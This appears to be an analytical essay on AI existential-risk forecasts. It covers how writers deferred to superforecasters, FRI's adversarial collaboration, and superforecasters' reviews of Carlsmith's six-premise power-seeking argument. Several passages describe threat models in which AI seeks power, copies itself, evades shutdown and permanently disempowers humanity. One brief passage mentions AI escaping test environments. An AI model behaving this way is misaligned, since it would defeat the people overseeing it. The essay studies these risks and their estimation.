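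By August 2026 Robins had decided that his method was "completely wrong". He dropped the other two discounts. He now thought that most past prophets of doom had little connection to the science they were warning about, while the people warning about AI include leading researchers. He also decided that officials had stayed silent only because they had missed the risk or were afraid to mention it.

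He kept the discount for superforecasters but reduced it. Dividing an estimate by five is the same as giving 80% weight to a forecast of zero, and he now gave the superforecasters 60%. He had two reasons for trusting them less: they earn their reputation on repeatable questions about the near future, and they have badly underestimated AI progress. His new starting estimate was 42.22%, and the superforecasters' latest median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, so his final figure was

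$$0.88\% + 0.4 \times (42.22\% - 0.88\%) = 17.42\%.$$

Most of the rise from 3.38% came from the new method. If he had applied it to his 37.5% from the year before, he would have got about 15.5%, so the year's events added less than two percentage points. His estimate is now five times what it was, but deferring to the superforecasters still lowers it by 25 points, more than Alexander lowered his. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* he calls the 60% "largely arbitrary" and says he could easily have chosen more or less.

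### Citing the numbers without deferring to them

Other people have used the superforecasters' estimates in an argument without saying that they had lowered their own. The philosopher William MacAskill did this in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), which introduced a series of essays arguing that people who care about the long-term future should focus more on making it good and less on ensuring that humanity survives. To show that most people expect humanity to survive this century, he cited extinction risks of 1% from superforecasters and 4% from Metaculus, and Ord's 16% for existential risk.

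A reader objected that the forecasters had spent far less time thinking about the problem than people who work on it, and that those people tend to become more pessimistic the longer they think about it. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* MacAskill replied that he hadn't meant to put much weight on the superforecasters, and that his own estimate was a little under 20%, which covers futures of almost no value as well as extinction. This is consistent with Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, where he says a chance of survival above 80% is close to his view.

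His argument didn't depend on the low number either. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10% of the value it could have, the loss from an imperfect future is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, while the loss from the risk of not surviving is $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$. The first loss is 36 times the second, and it stays larger until the risk of not surviving reaches 90%. With the superforecasters' 1% risk, which MacAskill chose not to use, the ratio would have been 891.

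Some less prominent writers have relied on the numbers more heavily. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the XPT should make people doubt that AI will transform the world soon. Someone from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours replied that the forecasts were from 2022 and that only about 30 superforecasters had answered the AGI question. The commenter agreed that the date mattered somewhat but said these forecasters had already expected fast progress and still thought extinction very unlikely, so even faster progress should raise their estimates only a little.

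One of the tournament's experts, a biologist, deferred more completely than any of these people. The biologist wrote that they had little to contribute on the AI questions and "just went with what everyone else was predicting". FRI's figures for AI experts don't include biologists, so this wouldn't have affected the 3%. But it would have affected the medians for experts as a whole, and treating every forecast in those medians as a separate judgement would count some opinions more than once.

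### Refusing to move

Among the people who declined to defer, Michael Dickens, who writes about effective altruism, is the most informative case because he usually does defer. He wrote in July 2025 that on most questions about the future, he reads the aggregate forecast on Metaculus or the prediction market Manifold and more or less believes it. He wanted to do the same for existential risk, particularly for engineered pandemics and nuclear winter, which he knows little about, but he concluded that none of the aggregates was reliable enough.

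The results didn't change his mind. He found little evidence that people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. The tournament's two groups had failed to agree, and even the experts' figure was far below his own. He admitted that he might be biased in assuming that people who give very low numbers don't understand the problem of aligning AI with human goals, but McCluskey's account fitted that assumption.

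Metaculus didn't help Dickens, because its forecasts seemed to contradict one another. Its users gave a 0.3% chance of human extinction before 2100, but another set of questions implied a 12% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%. Both can be right, since a 95% fall would leave hundreds of millions of people alive, but only if about one such collapse in forty ends in extinction. It seems unlikely that the forecasters had worked this out. Dickens also looked at a 2023 survey of AI experts, who expected AI to match humans at every task by 2047 but not to be able to automate all human labour until 2116.

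He had looked for someone to defer to, but decided that he trusted his own estimates more than any of these. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 50%, though he called his numbers poorly thought out and said that he endorsed them only weakly.

Others declined with less explanation. One XPT participant wrote that seeing the results hardly affected their forecast. They suspected that many participants had treated the estimates by Ord and Carlsmith mentioned in the question materials as the most extreme respectable opinion and hadn't wanted to go above them. A professional forecaster said that, to the extent he deferred to anyone, he would give most weight to individuals with good judgement who had thought about AI risk for a long time, such as Carlsmith, then to Samotsvety, then to a superforecaster aggregate. Carlsmith has already moved towards the superforecasters,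 so deferring to him still takes in a little of their view.

### Stated reasons and real ones

Three people are known to have lowered their estimates because of these numbers, and one of them has since decided to give the superforecasters less weight. Alexander's estimate fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. Robins subtracted 11 points because of the superforecasters in 2025 and 25 in 2026. Nobody knows the size of Carlsmith's change. All three kept estimates above the superforecasters' own, so none of them deferred completely.

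It's hard to tell how much the forecasts caused these changes. Robins wrote in 2025 that he had believed the risk was between 1% and 5% before doing his calculation, which gave 2.76%. He said he hadn't set out to confirm what he already thought, but a commenter suspected that he would have chosen stronger or weaker discounts if his starting figure had been different. The discount for superforecasters was the strongest of the three. Alexander said his number came from intuition, so he couldn't show why it had moved by that much.

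The three may also be unrepresentative, because they all write publicly about how they reach their opinions. Others may have lowered their estimates because of the 0.38%, or decided not to raise them, without saying so publicly. The number of people influenced is probably larger than three, but there's no way to tell how much larger.

The best evidence that the results changed someone's estimate would be a prediction that person wrote down, before the results came out, of how different results would change it. Of the three, only Carlsmith raised this point, and he hadn't made such a prediction.

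## Did superforecasters stay low after hearing the arguments?

Dickens and some others who refused to defer doubted that the tournament's superforecasters had properly considered the case for AI risk. If they hadn't, hearing it in full might have raised their 0.38% estimate. Some participants' accounts of the XPT support this doubt, and in 2023 FRI ran a second study that tested it.

### What participants said about the tournament debate

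McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He would rather have spent the time on a few points that decide how worried a person should be, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. In the passages that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says he never found a way to get the doubters to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. His main success was with the participant who couldn't see how an AI would ever understand cause and effect. After he pointed them to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the mathematics of causation, they began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected they had other objections that the two of them never discussed.

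Part of the failure was his own. Rosenberg and colleagues quote him as saying that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could think recent AI was hype, and that he was "unprepared to explain" in 2022 why he thought the opposite. So even superforecasters who were willing to listen may have heard a weak version of the case.

Other participants described their groups in the comments under Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten. One said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, and that one member thought human extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world. Another estimated that perhaps 20% of their group were still talking after the first round, and that many questions got answers from only two or three people. A third participant put a lot of thought into their opening forecasts, lost interest when nobody, including them, started a discussion, and asked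 to withdraw.

Two participants also doubted that FRI had classified them correctly. The one whose group included the religious objector believed FRI had counted them as a superforecaster, and said they weren't one. The other, a software engineer with no forecasting experience who had signed up after seeing the tournament on Alexander's blog, assumed FRI had classed them as an expert on existential risk and couldn't see why. Their comments are anonymous and can't be checked, but even if they are accurate, a few misclassified people would hardly change a median of 88 forecasts.

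One participant remembered the tournament differently. Their group had raised many theories and routes to extinction, including ones involving AI, and several members had written detailed, well-supported reasons. The group discussed AI a lot, but "it just didn't change people's minds". Few people changed their views on nuclear war or natural pandemics either, which this participant attributed to everyone working from the same basic information. Another commenter said they had taken part as a superforecaster and had a doctorate in machine learning. If so, McCluskey, who met only a small fraction of the participants, missed at least one specialist.

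The quality of the debate seems to have varied a lot between groups. The 0.38% figure includes forecasts from superforecasters who had argued about the question seriously and from others who had hardly debated it, and the tournament's results don't show which forecasts were which.

### A second study, on AI alone

According to one participant, FRI organised a follow-up after noticing that the tournament's format handled fundamental disagreements about AI badly. The follow-up ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. FRI announced the results in March 2024 in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

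In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together instead of publishing rival papers. Each side has to show it can state the other's view fairly, and the two try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

FRI recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. The sceptics had all put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT, and had impressed FRI or other participants with the quality of their reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. FRI began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. Several had strong public records in short-range forecasting.

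The sceptics started by reading *The Most Important Century*, a series in which Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could transform the world within decades. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might settle the disagreement. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. Participants also had an online forum, and most of the sceptics attended three sessions where they could question AI risk specialists, including one from DeepMind. FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. Over the eight weeks the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31.

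These are their probabilities for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, which the study defined as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics (11) | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned (11) | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell. Five of them raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one raised theirs only to correct a typing error. These look like small adjustments in both directions, and no sceptic ended above 2%.

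Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the political response to AI, including one who went from 60% to 30% partly for that reason. GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, had just come out, and governments and the public were paying attention. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that wouldn't count as one, and one gave no reason. Most of the small convergence therefore came from the news, and very little from the sceptics' arguments.

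Other adversarial collaborations also often end without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars who had finished 13 such projects. About 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The true success rate may be lower, since the survey included only people who had completed a project.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might not have understood each other, might have expected different things by 2030, might have expected different things in the longer run, or might have disagreed more fundamentally about how to judge the future.

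### Did each side understand the other?

Alexander had suggested that two months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, might not be enough for even a smart person to absorb the AI arguments. The sceptics in this study spent about 80 hours on AI alone, with better opponents, and still didn't change their estimates. That is good evidence against his suggestion, at least in their case.

In a survey at the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's own arguments with the other group's account of them. The lists mostly matched. For example, both groups reported that the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone and distrusted theoretical arguments without real examples.

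The concerned participants argued that survival needs many things to go right, some of them unlikely. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left this out, though it was one of the group's main arguments. The omission matters because the sceptics' own leading argument was the reverse, that extinction needs many things to go wrong. Someone who has only taken in the sceptics' argument will multiply small probabilities to get the chance of disaster, while someone who starts from the concerned group's will do the same to get the chance of safety.

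Some participants also said that the other side had misunderstood them or had its facts wrong. Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied with the sceptics and three were not. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding than being able to summarise an argument, and that it may take longer to reach. They call their evidence against this first explanation "moderate", which seems right.

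### Would events by 2030 settle it?

If the groups disagreed because they expected different things from the next few years, their views would converge as those years passed. FRI and the participants came up with about 250 questions whose answers might bring the groups closer to agreement, and FRI collected forecasts on the most promising ones. Participants spent about ten minutes each on most of these questions and about an hour each on four.

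To compare the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues used a measure called the value of information. It is the amount of uncertainty about AI catastrophe that a person expects to lose by learning the answer. Their published examples fit the standard formula from information theory. If $U$ is the catastrophe and $C$ is the event in the question, the value of the question is

$$H(P(U)) - \big[P(C)\,H(P(U\mid C)) + P(\neg C)\,H(P(U\mid \neg C))\big],$$

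where $H(p) = -p\log_{10}p-(1-p)\log_{10}(1-p)$ measures how uncertain someone is who gives a probability of $p$.

In one of their examples, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, her estimate of catastrophe rises to 28%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 15.7%. The question is worth about 0.0045 to Alice, which is about 2% of the 0.217 she would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The best questions for the concerned group as a whole were worth roughly the same percentage. Individuals' best questions did a little better, and for at least half the people in each group, one question was worth 5% to 10% of a certain answer.

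The sceptics' estimates were already so low that they could hardly have expected to learn much. By the averaging rule that Carlsmith followed, someone who began the study at 0.1% could allow at most a 10% chance that eight weeks of argument would bring them to 1% or more.

The table below gives some of the questions that mattered most to one group or the other. All the figures are group medians.

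| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' chance of the event | Concerned group's chance of the event | Sceptics' AI risk if it happens | Concerned group's AI risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates at the start of the study | | | 0.10% | 25% |
| Independent evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% | 17% |
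| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Developers try to disable or destroy a costly AI after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | 0.2% | 30% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |

The question about independent evaluators did the most to bring the groups together. A typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant began 22.7 percentage points apart and could expect to be about 21.5 points apart once they knew the answer, which closes about 5% of the gap. Much of the narrowing in percentage points would come if the evaluators find no such abilities by the end of 2030, in which case the concerned group's median falls to about 23%. If they do find them, the sceptics' median rises tenfold, but by less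 than one point.

Each group cared most about its own peers' opinions. The sceptics would ignore it if alignment researchers changed their minds. They would respond if superforecasters did, but if the median superforecaster's estimate rose to 5%, the median sceptic's would rise only to 1%. The concerned participants were a little more open to the other side's authorities.

Several popular topics were no help in settling the argument. The median person in each group wouldn't change their estimate at all after learning whether the US economy had averaged 4% growth, whether AI had written published academic reviews and best-selling apps, or whether the US government required testing before release.

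These numbers are rough. When participants spent ten minutes on the question about two deadly events, the concerned group's estimate, assuming the events happened, rose to 37%. When they spent an hour on a similar question, it fell to 17%. With eleven people in a group, the median can swing because a few people read the question differently. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a sceptic asked to imagine an AI resisting shutdown may picture something that only technically counts, while a concerned participant pictures an AI defying a government. They also didn't ask how people's estimates would change if several of these events occurred together, so the 5% doesn't limit how much the groups could converge by 2030.

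FRI has also looked for such questions with AI experts alone. Its AI Conditional Trees project uses their forecasts to build a branching set of conditional probabilities, chosen to be as informative as possible about AI risk.

### The longer run

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned participants 88%, that by 2100 there would be AI that outperforms humans mentally in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. FRI also asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes:

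- AI causes human extinction, whether deliberately, by accident or through misuse;
- misaligned AI halves the human population;
- average human well-being falls below 4 out of 10 because of AI misalignment, accidents or misuse.

The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that at least one of these would happen, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

They expected the harm at very different times. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. If the sceptics spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, only about 2.3 percentage points of it would fall before 2100. (They didn't spread it exactly evenly, but their forecasts were much more even than the concerned group's.)

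This suggests the sceptics mostly think the case for AI risk applies to later centuries, rather than rejecting it. But they expect AI to beat humans at nearly every kind of mental work by 2100, and then expect humans to stay in charge for another 350 years. FRI lists this puzzle among its open questions. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people.

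Timing and definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. When FRI asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humans within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their estimate for existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 32%. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains part of the sceptics' low estimate for existential catastrophe, but the two groups still disagreed widely about a disaster that could leave billions alive.

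A reader of FRI's announcement objected that the main definition leaves out most of what worries him. He expects that AIs that seized power would probably preside over a booming economy and might keep many people alive, so only about a quarter of the existential risk he expects from takeover would count. FRI replied that it had struggled to write a checkable question about permanent loss of control, and that its concerned advisers had thought extinction and collapse covered enough. It had tried to capture loss of control with the question about AI displacing humans, but called that question "highly imperfect" because it would also count a future in which people happily leave their decisions to AI advisers. The study therefore gives much less information about how likely the sceptics think an AI takeover is than about how likely they think mass death is.

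### Different habits of judgement

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. The researchers present this as a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI.

It's hard to be sure that the two groups have different standards for arguments, because the researchers only watched them argue about AI. One reader pointed out that if the concerned participants trust long arguments only on this subject, it may be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. Another reader suggested a more innocent explanation. Nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, so a sceptic can point to history, while anyone who expects a break with history has to explain why, which takes several steps. If so, the two groups could have the same standards and still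 argue differently.

FRI noticed that the sceptics spent more time on each question and met more of their deadlines, and raised the possibility that personality affects views on AI risk. But the study didn't measure personality, and the extra time might equally reflect the sceptics' habits as professional forecasters or the additional reading FRI had given them.

### The sceptics were sceptical by design

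FRI chose the sceptics because their estimates were low, so the study can't show how a typical superforecaster would respond to the same eight weeks. Sceptics had to be under 1%, which wasn't very restrictive because the median superforecaster in the XPT was at 0.38%. But the people FRI picked began with a median of 0.10%, which is low even among those under 1%. They had also already been through the XPT, so anyone its arguments had pushed above 1% wasn't eligible.

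David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT, argued in the discussion under FRI's announcement that the result still counted against the case for high risk, since a long argument that fails to persuade careful people is probably weak. When others objected that FRI had selected these people for disagreeing, he conceded the point and combined the two studies. He said the superforecasters in the XPT were close to a random draw and hadn't moved, which critics blamed on the lack of time and the choice of experts. He added that FRI then fixed both problems, and its sceptics still hadn't moved. He therefore thought the less sceptical superforecasters most likely wouldn't have moved either. He even said that no amount of exposure to the arguments would take the median much above 0.75%.

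Neither study tested how typical superforecasters respond to a thorough debate. The XPT included typical superforecasters, but its debate was patchy. The later study held a thorough debate with unusually firm sceptics, leaving out the superforecasters with higher estimates, who were the most likely to have responded to a better debate.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a thorough hearing would persuade a third of all superforecasters, and the same share of firm sceptics, to go above 2%. The chance that none of the eleven sceptics would end above 2% is then $(2/3)^{11}$, or about 1%, so the result is strong evidence against this. Now suppose that a thorough hearing would still persuade a third of typical superforecasters but only 5% of firm sceptics. The chance of the same result is then $0.95^{11}$, or about 57%, so the result is hardly any evidence against this.

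Mathers's argument is better supported for the median than for individuals. If a third of the superforecasters raised their estimates to 10%, the new median would be the 75th percentile of the others' estimates, which could still be quite low. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that argument alone would bring the superforecasters' median near the concerned group's 20%, but they can't show whether it would have stayed at 0.38% or risen to 1% or 2%.

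One of the two domain experts among the sceptics joined the discussion and took a middle position. They said the sceptics could plausibly have started low, found holes in their early thinking and raised their estimates by a few points. That didn't happen, so the study gives some information despite the way FRI chose its participants.

### The recall that Alexander mentioned

In May 2023, FRI called back a few XPT participants, which reassured Alexander that their forecasts weren't out of date. This was probably part of the same adversarial collaboration, though neither Alexander nor FRI says so outright. The dates match, and the sceptics in the collaboration all came from the XPT. Two tournament participants also mentioned, in the comments under Alexander's post, that they had joined an FRI follow-up about AI. One of them, whom McCluskey had pointed to Pearl, was still a sceptic afterwards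 and thought the follow-up had better experts.

If the recall and the adversarial collaboration involved the same superforecasters, Alexander's evidence was weaker than it looked. The people who stood by their forecasts would be the eleven whom FRI had chosen for their low estimates, and the other superforecasters might have reacted differently to GPT-4. It would also be a mistake to cite the two exercises as separate confirmations that superforecasters don't change their minds.

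### What would move the sceptics

The sceptics didn't trust theories about how AI might come to seek power, but they generally said they would take notice if independent evaluators found the abilities those theories predict. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them about the possibility that METR, an organisation that tests whether advanced AI could cause catastrophes, or a similar project would conclude that the best models can devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation, all while operating "in the wild". The sceptics put the chance of this by the end of 2030 at 1%, and said it would raise their median forecast to 1%.

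That is a tenfold increase, but it still leaves them at a twentieth of the concerned group's final estimate, so even a dramatic finding would probably not bring the two sides together. The sceptics also said they would halve their estimate, to 0.05%, if AI investment fell to a quarter of its 2021 level.

The exact wording of the questions matters when judging the safety tests and incidents of 2025 and 2026. An AI that breaks out of a test environment, or resists being switched off in an experiment, provides evidence about only one of the three abilities. A company that disables or destroys a model costing at least $10 million because it sought power would meet the condition in a different question, but the sceptics said that would raise their estimate only from 0.10% to 0.20%. Pausing a model's training or delaying its release doesn't clearly meet either condition. Several partial findings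 together might still move the sceptics more than any one of them, but FRI never asked about combinations.

The sceptics gave these answers in spring 2023, and people don't always react to an event as they predicted. Only new forecasts from the same eleven people could show what they think now. The closest thing to an update is the superforecasters' median of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, which Robins used in August 2026, compared with 0.73% in the XPT. The newer figure doesn't come from the eleven sceptics as a group, and it has an earlier deadline than the study's questions. But it gives no sign that superforecasters are approaching a 5% chance of extinction, the change of opinion that the sceptics said would be most informative to them.

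## Which steps of the argument for AI risk do superforecasters doubt?

Two superforecasters who both said 0.38% in the XPT might have rejected different steps of the argument for AI risk. Good Judgment's reviews of Carlsmith's report are more informative, because each reviewer gave a probability for every step of the same argument. Most of the disagreement was about the later steps, especially what happens after AI systems have already done enormous damage.

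The project started in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a foundation that collapsed later that year. Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, took it over and recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, submitted forecasts independently. They then questioned one another on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in, and everyone could make a final update in May 2023. The published aggregate is the median of those final forecasts. Unlike the forecasters in the XPT, they had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 before they finished.

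### The six premises

*AI Probability Trees* summarises the three properties of the AI systems in Carlsmith's argument. The systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand, reasonably accurately, what they could do if they gained power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

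As before, each probability assumes the earlier premises. The "so far" columns multiply the probabilities down to that row.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | So far | Superforecasters, May 2023 | So far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
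| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage or something comparable | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's estimate of the overall risk, found by multiplying his probabilities for each premise, is about 25 times the superforecasters'. But their product for the first three premises is twice his, so they doubt the later premises more than he does. They thought powerful AI was more likely to be feasible by 2070 than he did, and they expected it to be harder to make safe. Citing superforecasters as evidence that alignment will be easy therefore gets their view backwards.

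Even after the fourth premise the two estimates are close, at 14% and 10%. The gap opens after that.

Carlsmith's probability for the last three premises together is 49 times the superforecasters'. His estimate is 2.6 times theirs for large failures, 8 times for disempowerment and 2.4 times for whether disempowerment is a catastrophe. If the superforecasters kept their first three answers and accepted his last three, they would reach about 10%, twice his original total.

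### Is 0.2% what they believe?

The superforecasters also estimated the probability that all six premises are true. Their median was 1%, five times the product of their answers for the individual premises. Carlsmith had expected that the two might differ and had added a survey question about the "multiple stage fallacy", the worry that splitting an argument into many steps makes its conclusion look less likely than it is.

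This could happen in two ways. Forecasters may be reluctant to give very high probabilities, and someone who never goes above 90% on any of six steps can't end above 53%, however strong the argument. They may also fail to imagine properly that the earlier steps have come true. The fifth premise should be judged for a world where misaligned AI has already caused a trillion-dollar disaster, but it is easy to judge it for today's world instead.

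Some of the forecasts from September 2022 look like the second mistake. One reviewer gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% overall. The product of that reviewer's six answers is 0.007%, about 700 times lower than the stated total. Another gave 40%, 15% and 10% for the last three and 15% overall, but the product of all six was 0.4%. Both sets of numbers make more sense if the reviewer estimated the probability of each event without assuming the previous ones had happened. For 13 of the 21, though, the overall figure was the product, allowing for rounding.

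The gap between 0.2% and 1% could also arise without anyone making a mistake, because the product of the median estimates for each step can differ from the median of people's totals. Suppose an argument has two steps, and three people give them probabilities of 80% and 10%, 10% and 80%, and 10% and 10%. Their totals are 8%, 8% and 1%, so the median total is 8%. But the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those gives 1%.

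The product of the median forecasts for the six premises can be higher or lower than the median overall forecast. In September 2022 the product was 0.9% and the overall forecast was 0.3%. By May 2023 the product had fallen to 0.2% and the overall forecast had risen to 1%. Some people changed their minds and others joined, so it's impossible to say how much of the fivefold gap in May 2023 comes from the bias that the objection describes.

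The 1% is probably the better summary of what the superforecasters believed, since they gave that answer when asked. It also suggests that at least one of their later answers was too low. If the whole gap came from the fifth premise, their probability for disempowerment would have to be 24% instead of 5%.

Some people think the argument's structure makes the risk look too small. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, calls Carlsmith's 5% "much too low". Like the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration, he thinks many things must go right for humanity to survive. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland similarly objects that Carlsmith asks how to avoid a catastrophe, when he could have asked how to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.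 If Soares and Lifland are right, both totals in the table are too low. But Carlsmith and the superforecasters used the same six steps, so this can't be the main reason their estimates differ.

### From a disaster to a loss of control

The fourth premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, which was about 1% of the world's yearly output in 2021. The third premise is about which systems are easier to build, so even if it is true, a company might notice that a system is unsafe and not deploy it. Smaller failures would probably come first and make people more careful. These are decent reasons for giving the fourth premise a probability below Carlsmith's 65%.

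Some of the September forecasts went much further than these reasons could justify. One reviewer was certain that there would be strong incentives to build APS systems and that safe versions would be much harder to build, yet put the chance of large failures at one in 100,000. That would require almost perfect caution from every developer for decades, even though caution is expensive.

The superforecasters with AI expertise were less worried about this step than the others. The ten whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts gave a median probability of 13.5% for large failures, and the median for the other eleven was 40%. The groups are small, but this is evidence that the low estimates didn't come only from people who knew little about AI.

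A 5% forecast for the fifth premise means that humans stay in control, or regain it by 2070, in 19 out of 20 worlds where misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. There is a reasonable case for this. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the world several trillion dollars without threatening human control, and a disaster that people could trace to AI would give governments a strong reason to act.

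A weaker reason is that new technologies have never caused human extinction. One critic who has talked to a few superforecasters about AI says this was the main kind of argument he heard. He replies that AI is more like a new and smarter species than an ordinary technology. Whichever comparison is right, the history of past technologies is much less useful for judging the fifth premise than for judging the overall question of extinction, because the premise already assumes that AI has behaved in a way no earlier technology has. A forecaster who lowers the probability of every step because extinction is historically rare counts the same fact several times.

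Soares has a more serious objection to the 5%. He thinks only a narrow range of AI systems could do enormous damage and still be stoppable. Much weaker systems couldn't do that much harm by seeking power, and much stronger ones would win. If so, a trillion-dollar disaster that people recover from is unlikely, and in most cases where the fourth premise holds, the fifth does too. He also expects governments and companies to respond badly to any warning they do get. His own estimate for the whole argument was above 77%.

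The strength of this objection depends mostly on how quickly AI improves. If AI systems go from ordinary to too powerful to stop in a few months, there may be no time for a disaster that people could recover from. If the change takes decades, there will be many systems of intermediate ability, and people will have chances to learn from them. Carlsmith's 40% is compatible with a substantial probability of either fast or gradual change. The superforecasters' 5% makes sense only if one is fairly confident that the change will be gradual, or that humans could beat even very capable systems.

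The reviewers disagreed widely about this. In September, nine of the 21 put the chance of disempowerment at 20% or more, and seven put it at 1% or less. The median was 13.5%, and it had fallen to 5% by May 2023. Forecasts for the whole argument ranged from zero to 15%. Five reviewers, about a quarter, gave 5% or more, which was at least as high as Carlsmith's estimate in his original report.

Carlsmith also found problems in the data. One reviewer's entries of 0.01% didn't match their written review, so he replaced them with figures from the text. Small errors like this have little effect on a median, but they can mislead readers about what superforecasters think of a particular step.

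### Is losing control a catastrophe?

The reviewers were unusually divided on the sixth premise. In September, nine gave it 95% or more, seven gave it 20% or less, four gave it something in between, and one gave no clear answer. The median was 20% among the AI experts and 96.5% among the others.

The split looks more like two groups answering different questions than a disagreement about facts. Some may have thought humans could live well without being in charge, or that a future run by AI could be valuable in its own right. Others may have forgotten to assume the earlier premises, since the two reviewers whose overall estimates didn't match their answers to the individual steps also gave low answers here. When answers cluster at both ends, a few people changing sides can move the median a long way. The median fell from 76.5% to 40% by May.

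Carlsmith declined to defer on this premise because it is largely ethical, and leaving it out greatly narrows the gap between his estimate and the superforecasters'. Multiplying the probabilities of the remaining premises gives a chance of permanent disempowerment of 5.4% for him and 0.5% for them, a factor of ten instead of 25. If we use their direct answer of 1% and assume that it includes their 40% for the last step, they would put disempowerment at about 2.5%, just under half of Carlsmith's figure. Someone who thinks that losing control forever would obviously be a catastrophe, and wants to know how likely superforecasters think it is, should therefore use a figure closer to 2.5% than to 0.2%.

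Carlsmith's 5% estimate was out of date by the time the reviews were finished. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, he raised it to more than 10% about a year after the original report. The superforecasters' 1% is usually described as five times lower than Carlsmith's estimate, but it was at least ten times lower than his latest one.

### What happens after 2070

Every premise has the same 2070 deadline, so forecasters who expect events to unfold slowly will give the later premises lower probabilities. If APS systems arrive in 2060, only ten years remain for one of them to cause a disaster and for the disaster to become permanent. A forecaster may therefore give the fifth premise a low probability because they expect it to come true after 2070, or because they doubt it ever will.

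Good Judgment's extra questions show that the superforecasters' answers depended on the deadline. They put the chance of AGI at 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that by 2200 losing control of it will have caused human extinction or drastically curtailed humanity's future potential. Even if all of their 1% risk by 2070 falls in futures with AGI, it comes to only 2.5% of those futures (1% divided by 40%), so more than half of the 6% must fall after 2070.

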